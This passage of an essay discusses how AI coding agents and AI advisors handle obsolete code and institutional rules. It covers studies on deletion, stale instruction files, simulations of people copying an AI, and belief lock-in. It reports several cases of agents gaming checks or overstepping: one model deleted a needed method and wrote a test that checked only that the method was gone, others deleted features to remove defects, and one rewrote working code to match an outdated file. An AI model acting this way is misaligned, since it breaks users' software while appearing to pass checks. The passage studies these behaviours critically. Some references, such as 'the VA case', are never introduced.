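People can often check whether a piece of code is needed by removing it and running the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still works. Coding agents, AI systems that read and change code, constantly have to decide whether to keep or remove code.

When a repair requires removing old code, AI agents often leave it in place. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that models edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines they needed to delete, but removed only 44.6% to 51.6% of those lines. Training seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers trained a small model on code data that included 0.7% deletion examples, its rate of avoiding deletions fell by 13.9 percentage points on a deletion test.

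*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the instruction matters. The researchers restored code that developers had deleted from 34 open-source projects, choosing code that made the current version fail some of its tests. Agents had to find the obsolete code and remove it without breaking anything else. The researchers withheld each project's history, which would have revealed the answer.

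One experiment on 40 tasks replaced the instruction to clean up obsolete code with a general request to repair the software. The code and the time limit stayed the same.

| Model | Obsolete lines removed when told to clean up | Obsolete lines removed when told only to repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% |

The agents' scores for restoring the software's functions changed much less, by at most 6.3 points. They could apparently fix many of the failures while leaving most of the old code in place. Yuan and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but an agent that hasn't been asked to remove old code and has no record of why it exists may be right to leave it.

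Even with explicit instructions, the agents left obsolete code in place and removed code that was still needed. GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, removed 76.2% of the obsolete lines across all 200 tasks but fully solved only 23% of the tasks. In 115 of the 791 runs that began with some tests passing, or about 15%, agents broke at least one of those tests. Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current software still needed, then wrote a test that passed because it checked only that the method was gone.

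In a different task, models deleted too much. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave three Anthropic models proposed changes to software and told them to fix any problems the changes introduced. The problems were often in the code for a new feature, so deleting the feature was the shortest way to remove them. Working alone, Fable deleted the feature in 44 of 125 runs.

The researchers then added an automatic checker that reported defects to the agent and, in one version, also reported any features the agent had removed. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent removed the feature.

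| Model | Working alone | Checker without deletion reports | Checker with deletion reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | 44 | 17 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Haiku | 13 | 19 | 7 |

Once the checker reported deletions, agents usually kept the feature and rewrote the faulty code. The VA script had no comparable check for whether a flagged contract kept patients or staff safe.

### What tests, comments and history can prevent

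Tests protect only the behavior they cover. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined ways to strip unneeded code from agents' changes automatically. After the most thorough pruning, 89.1% of the changes still passed the tests for their task. Most of the code it wrongly removed did something that neither the project's tests nor the agent's own tests covered. Similarly, a short hospital pilot misses harms too rare to occur while it runs.

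When agents audited their own changes instead, they found only about a third of the unneeded code, but their removals broke just 1.8% of the working changes. A hospital that cares more about avoiding harm than about removing every useless rule might prefer that result.

Comments and names can help an agent understand code or mislead it. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that models did better when the original comments were left alone, and suggests that models may rely too much on names and too little on what the code does. If so, an agent may keep useless code because its name sounds important, or delete a safeguard because its name doesn't.

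Outdated written rules can lead AI agents to break working code. Many projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, such as which conventions to follow. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examined cases where these files no longer matched the code. Claude Code followed the existing code in only 7.5% of its choices, and Codex CLI in 0.8%. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

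Adding one sentence raised the two shares to 94.4% and 88.3% and stopped the rewriting. Both agents also reported every conflict they found between the file and the code.

Codex CLI was preserving an old rule while destroying a current practice, so neither "conservative" nor "reformist" describes it well. An AI advising a hospital could make the same mistake by telling nurses to return to the procedure in the policy binder when the ward had improved on it years ago. The advisor should report the mismatch and ask which version is current.

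None of these studies tested whether access to a project's history prevents wrongful deletions. History might help a great deal, because a note written when a developer added some code can record the failure that code was meant to prevent. It could also mislead an agent into treating a solved problem as a current one, as the stale instruction files did.

### Instructions, records and the model's own lean

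| Task | What the system had to work with | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an answer to a moral dilemma | A short story | Often inaction, but some models leaned towards action |
| Find dispensable VA contracts | The opening pages and vague criteria | Flagged some essential services |
| Remove obsolete code | Current code without its history | Removed much of it, along with some needed code |
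| Repair software containing obsolete code | The same | Left most of the obsolete code |
| Fix a defect in a new feature | The proposed change | Sometimes deleted the feature |

No single inclination to conserve or reform explains all these results. The best evidence that instructions influence what AI systems do comes from the two coding experiments that changed the wording but not the code. Asking for repairs instead of cleanup cut deletions by 28 to 37 percentage points, and one sentence about the outdated files changed the agents' choices by 87 points. The deletion reports are similarly good evidence that what a system can see affects what it removes.

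But models also differ when given the same instructions and records. With the outdated files, Codex CLI rewrote working code in a quarter of its runs, while Claude Code never did. Fable deleted features more than three times as often as Haiku when working alone. The Llama comparison and the training on examples of deletion suggest that developers can change these tendencies, perhaps without intending to.

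The evidence is weaker for advice about institutions. The coding agents were carrying out tasks, not advising someone whether to keep a rule, and the VA case has no comparison that separates the effect of the instruction from the effects of the missing information or the age of the models.

A hospital could test whether the wording of a question changes its AI advisor's advice about old rules. It picks 20 rules and asks the advisor, in separate sessions, which ones it could drop, which ones it should keep, and what each one prevents. It then repeats the questions with the incident reports attached. Suppose the advisor would drop 12 rules when asked to find cuts but only 4 when asked what to keep. The wording changed its advice on at least 8 rules, which staff should examine before acting. If the gap shrinks when the advisor has the incident reports, better records are part of the remedy.

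## Developers' instructions about convention, and the effect of giving everyone the same advice

A hospital chooses how to word its questions, but the company that built the model has already trained it to behave in certain ways. AI companies publish documents about how their models should act. If a company trains its model to stick to established practice, every hospital that uses the model may get advice that favors established practice.

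### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company was moving from a simple list of principles towards teaching Claude why it should act in certain ways. A spokesperson said that in new situations models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". This approach is like copying a predecessor's goal rather than their actions, and it carries the same risk of misidentifying the goal.

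OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. OpenAI also expects models to fill in vague instructions while limiting side effects in the real world, so an agent told to "tidy up" a hospital's medication policies should probably archive the old ones rather than delete them. In the first version of the Spec, from 2024, OpenAI listed respect for social norms and the law under the aim of reflecting well on the company. A company's reputation is a reason for its product to follow norms, but it isn't evidence that those norms work.

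In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code's overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI. Models must not try to evade human oversight (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*), and they must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft. It asked for public comments and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

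These rules mostly cover what a model does itself and leave it considerable freedom in what it advises. Suppose an AI agent runs the hospital's medication software and concludes that the second reading of the label is pointless. It should not switch off the request for a second signature on its own authority, but it can tell the head of nursing what it found and suggest a trial on one ward. If it kept its doubts to itself to seem cautious, she would have less control, because she would not know there was a decision to make.

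The difference between advising and acting shrinks when nobody reviews the advice. If a manager approves every recommendation within seconds, the advisor is in effect making the decisions and needs nearly as much caution as an agent that changes the rules itself.

### Why a model should act conventionally, and whom that favours

An AI system has good reasons to follow a convention it disagrees with. It usually sees only part of the situation, and it may have no way to ask a colleague who knows the rest. Someone may have given it false information to get a safeguard removed. It can also reach a wrong conclusion through a long series of plausible steps, so a conflict with a rule nearly everyone accepts is a sign that one of the steps may be mistaken.

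Another reason is that a model repeats its mistakes. Suppose 500 hospitals face the same decision, and any advisor has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If each hospital hires its own consultant, and the consultants err independently, about 25 hospitals make the mistake, and comparing them with the other 475 may reveal it. If all 500 use one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all of them make the mistake. The average is still 25, but when the model is wrong, no hospital has made a different decision that could serve as a comparison.

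Conventional advice can also repeat one mistake many times, as when a model tells 500 hospitals to keep a useless check. But people have usually already seen the common failures of an old practice, whereas a new one may fail in ways nobody expects. That justifies caution about changing every hospital at once, but not about trying a change at a few.

Critics can also object that defaulting to convention favours those who benefit from current arrangements. Suppose senior nurses have always chosen their shifts first, so newly qualified nurses work most of the nights. A new nurse asks an AI advisor whether to complain. An advisor that leans towards convention may tell her to wait her turn, although the custom may have lasted only because senior nurses draw up the rota.

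The model's training data may also skew what it treats as normal. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) points out that AI systems often learn from the most available data, which over-represent some cultures and experiences. For example, senior nurses may have written most of the scheduling guides the model learned from.

The objection is much stronger against conventional advice than against conventional conduct. Few people would want an AI agent to rewrite the rota because it thought the rota unfair. The agent can leave the rota alone and still tell the new nurse who gains from the custom and how she could propose a different one. Breaking with convention also doesn't always help people with less power. A rule that managers must give two weeks' notice of a shift change is a convention too, and new nurses may depend on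 it most.

### An AI advisor that learns the average

In Rogers's model, easy copying did not improve a group's average result, because copiers stopped producing new information. Collins and colleagues added an AI system that everyone can copy. Their simulation works as follows:

1. A thousand people try to find the behaviour that suits present conditions. In each round there is a 1% chance (u = 0.01) that the right behaviour changes, which makes everyone's current behaviour wrong.
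2. Someone who investigates alone succeeds 66% of the time. Subtracting 5% for the cost of investigating leaves an effective success rate of 0.627.
3. Anyone can copy the AI for nothing. The AI learns the average of the whole population, so if 70% of people had the right behaviour in the last round, it passes on the right behaviour 70% of the time.
4. People with the right behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving to the next round, and the others have an 85% chance. Newcomers inherit their way of learning from survivors, so successful ways of learning spread.

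Over the long run, about 58% of the population had the right behaviour (0.627 × 0.93). The figure was the same when the researchers left the AI out, and when they made the AI relatively more attractive by making it harder or less reliable to copy other people.

As in Rogers's model, people switch to copying, here from the AI, until it works no better than investigating.

Collins and colleagues tried several remedies.

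| Remedy | Effect on long-run success |
|---|---|
| Make the AI unavailable when investigating is likely to work better | None, though people relied on the AI much less |
| Try the AI's answer, then investigate if it fails | From 0.58 to about 0.89 |
| Update the AI more often | Helps up to a point, especially when conditions change fast |
| Let the AI investigate for itself | A large gain if it does so cheaply and well, but a loss if it is often wrong and people don't check |

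The researchers plot these effects without giving numbers, so the 0.89 was calculated from their formulas. The formulas also give about 0.85 when u is 10% and 0.71 when u is 50%, so checking still helps when conditions change fast, though less.

Of the first two remedies, deciding in advance when to use the AI spares individuals some bad advice but leaves the population no better informed. The other, trying the AI's answer and investigating its failures, gives the population new information, which the AI then learns. For a hospital, that would mean running drills on a recommended procedure as well as deciding which questions staff may put to the AI.

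The people in the simulation always know whether an answer worked. If everyone used this remedy but noticed only half of the failures, the formulas would give a success rate of about 0.79. If they noticed only one failure in ten, the rate would be 0.43, lower than with no AI.

The model is deliberately simple. It has one right behaviour for everyone, although hospitals with different pumps may need different rules. It also keeps u fixed, but Collins and colleagues note that AI may alter how fast conditions change.

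### When people and models repeat each other's beliefs

In that simulation the AI's information gets old, but nobody becomes more confident in it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how confidence could grow as well. A nurse believes that a second check catches most errors. A model learns this from her and others like her. When she asks the model, it repeats the belief, and she takes the answer as independent support. She becomes surer, and the next version of the model learns from her increased confidence. The researchers call it *lock-in* when a belief becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

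They worked out when this happens in a group made up of one AI and N − 1 people. Everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number, such as a catch rate, and keeps making new measurements of it. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group locks in a false belief if

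(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, having both weights above 0.1 is enough. When the researchers set the product to 0.9, the simulated groups approached the true value, but when they set it to 1.1, every group settled on a false one.

New measurements keep coming in, but they don't correct the mistake because the group counts its oldest measurements again and again. At 1.1, each measurement eventually counts about 10% more than one made one trip around the loop later, so the earliest ones dominate. This is like giving old cases a discount weight *a* above 1, which statisticians rule out when they combine old trials with new ones. The weight arises without anyone in the group choosing it, because people treat the AI's answer as independent of what they told it.

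A chatbot with millions of users does not automatically meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. People also check facts, and models can learn from sources other than human opinion.

The researchers next simulated the process in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people, whose opinions were taken from an online debating forum, and an authority that summarised those opinions and announced the result. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. But the simulation introduced no new evidence, and one model played every part, so the convergence may partly reflect how that model responds to authority.

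They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion.

| Comparison | Diversity of moral, political and religious ideas |
|---|---|
| Over the year, among users of GPT-4 | Fell |
| Over the year, among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rose |
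| Trend after each of three switches to a newer model version | Turned downward each time |
| The most active 1% of users, after version switches | Fell, but not significantly on the main measure |

The downward turns are the most interesting result, since most other influences on what people write about would change gradually. But the turns varied somewhat with the measure of diversity, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they do not yet know what caused them. The study measured which ideas people mentioned, not whether they believed those ideas or whether the ideas were false. It gives some reason to suspect that models narrow what people discuss, but little reason to think that false beliefs have become locked in.

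### What fresh data can repair

A mathematical result from July 2026 is more reassuring. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a language model whose developer repeatedly retrains it on a mixture of real data and text from the previous version. If a fraction λ of each mixture comes from the previous version, then after t rounds

remaining error = λ^t × starting error

If 10% of the data is fresh each round, λ is 0.9. The error then halves after about seven rounds and falls to a tenth after 22. Even a small share of real data is eventually enough, but the model never improves without any.

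This seems to contradict the lock-in model, in which people also keep adding fresh measurements, but the difference is how much those measurements count. Hardt shows that the error can still disappear when the fresh share shrinks over time, as long as it does not shrink too fast. If the share starts at 10% and is divided by 1.1 every round, about 32% of the original error never disappears. Something similar happens in lock-in, where the group's confidence in its old beliefs grows so quickly that new measurements hardly count.

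Keeping all the old data greatly slows the correction. Suppose a developer adds the same amount of data each round, 10% of it real, to a pool that retains everything from earlier rounds. Once the pool is large, halving the remaining error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the developer has already completed. Developers who want their models to keep up with change therefore have good reason to give old machine-written text less weight.

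Hardt's result for language models assumes that the real data are independent of the model. Much of what people write may soon violate this assumption, because they will have consulted an AI first. Other results in the paper allow for some dependence. If 90% of clicks on a website depend on where a model places an item and 10% on the item's quality, suitably adjusted retraining still eventually ranks items by quality. But some of the data must reflect the world rather than the model. A drill with planted errors can provide such data, but a survey in which nurses repeat what their AI advisor told them cannot.

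A stable signal can also be wrong. For decades most doctors agreed that babies should sleep on their fronts, and a model retrained on their latest writing would have settled on the same advice. Doctors needed data on which babies died to correct the advice.

Speed matters too. Suppose a procedure changes and a company retrains its model once a year on data that is 10% fresh, all of it describing the new procedure. After seven years, the model would still give the old answer almost half the time. Hardt's result shows that feedback need not carry models away from reality, but it is less reassuring when conditions change every few years or people stop gathering their own evidence.

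### Whether AI wears away expertise

People can gather that evidence only if they keep the skills to do so. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI threatens these skills. Civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press adapt because the people inside them learn from one another and sometimes challenge the way things are done. In the professors' view, AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people. An institution could then lose its ability to change even if the AI's answers were good.

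The argument also applies to hospitals. A junior nurse who asks a senior colleague about a pump setting may also hear about the night someone got it wrong. If she asks an AI advisor instead, she gets the setting faster but may never hear that story. In twenty years there may be nobody on the ward who knows why the setting is checked a second time, and the advisor will have only the files to draw on.

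Collins and colleagues simulated a simple version of this loss, in which each time someone copied the AI, their own chance of investigating successfully fell by a tenth. Seven uses would lower it from 0.627 to 0.30. When people checked the AI's answers but could learn from nobody else, this loss of skill made the population do worse.

The result was better when people could also learn from one another. Copying a person took more effort but did not weaken the copier's skills, and over time people copied each other more often and the population kept its high success rate. This suggests that the damage is avoidable, though real nurses may not notice their skills fading or have time to learn from a person instead.

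The best reply to Hartzog and Silbey is that AI's effect on expertise depends on how an institution uses it, and that institutions also lose expertise without AI. Staff retire, nobody records the reasons for rules, and people end up signing for checks they haven't really done. An AI advisor could interview the senior nurse before she leaves, attach her story to the rule, and show it to every new nurse who asks about the pump. It could also ask nurses for their own judgment before giving its answer, so that they keep practising that skill.

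That reply shows that institutions could do this, but it doesn't show that most will. Asking for a nurse's judgment first takes time, and a hospital that bought the system to save time will be tempted to turn that step off. A hospital can check whether skills are fading by running some drills without the AI and comparing results from year to year.

### Why somebody has to test the alternative

An advisor can give each hospital the best available advice and still leave hospitals as a group worse off. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.6 chance that a second nurse at the pump is the better safeguard and a 0.4 chance that a pharmacist checking remotely is. A hospital gains 1 a year from using the better method and 0 from using the other. The best advice for any single hospital is then to use the nurse.

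If all 500 hospitals follow this advice, they can expect a total of 300 a year, and they will never learn whether the pharmacist would have been better. Suppose instead that 25 of them use the pharmacist for one year, and that this settles the question.

| Plan | Expected total in the first year | Expected total in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 hospitals use the nurse | 300 | 300 |
| 25 hospitals try the pharmacist first | 295 | 500 |

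The trial reduces the first year's total by 5 and then adds 200 a year until conditions change. But each of the 25 hospitals loses 0.2 on average during the trial, and one hospital acting alone would learn too little to settle the question. Each would rather let others do the testing, so an advisor that considers only the hospital it is advising will recommend the nurse 500 times.

An advisor can introduce some variety without giving any hospital worse advice. If it takes account of each hospital's pumps, staffing and patients, it will recommend using the pharmacist where that is likely to work better, and other hospitals can learn from the results. They need to interpret them carefully, because a method may do well only where conditions suit it.

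If local differences do not produce enough variety, a health authority or a group of hospitals can organise a trial. An AI advisor can help by finding the hospitals where the trial would be safest and by pooling their results. It should not secretly create variety by giving some hospitals advice it considers worse. The head of nursing asked what was best for her patients, and she can agree to a trial only if she knows about it.

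She also cannot see that 499 other hospitals received the same recommendation. The company that runs the model has that information and could tell the health authority when nearly every hospital is making the same choice and nobody is testing an alternative.
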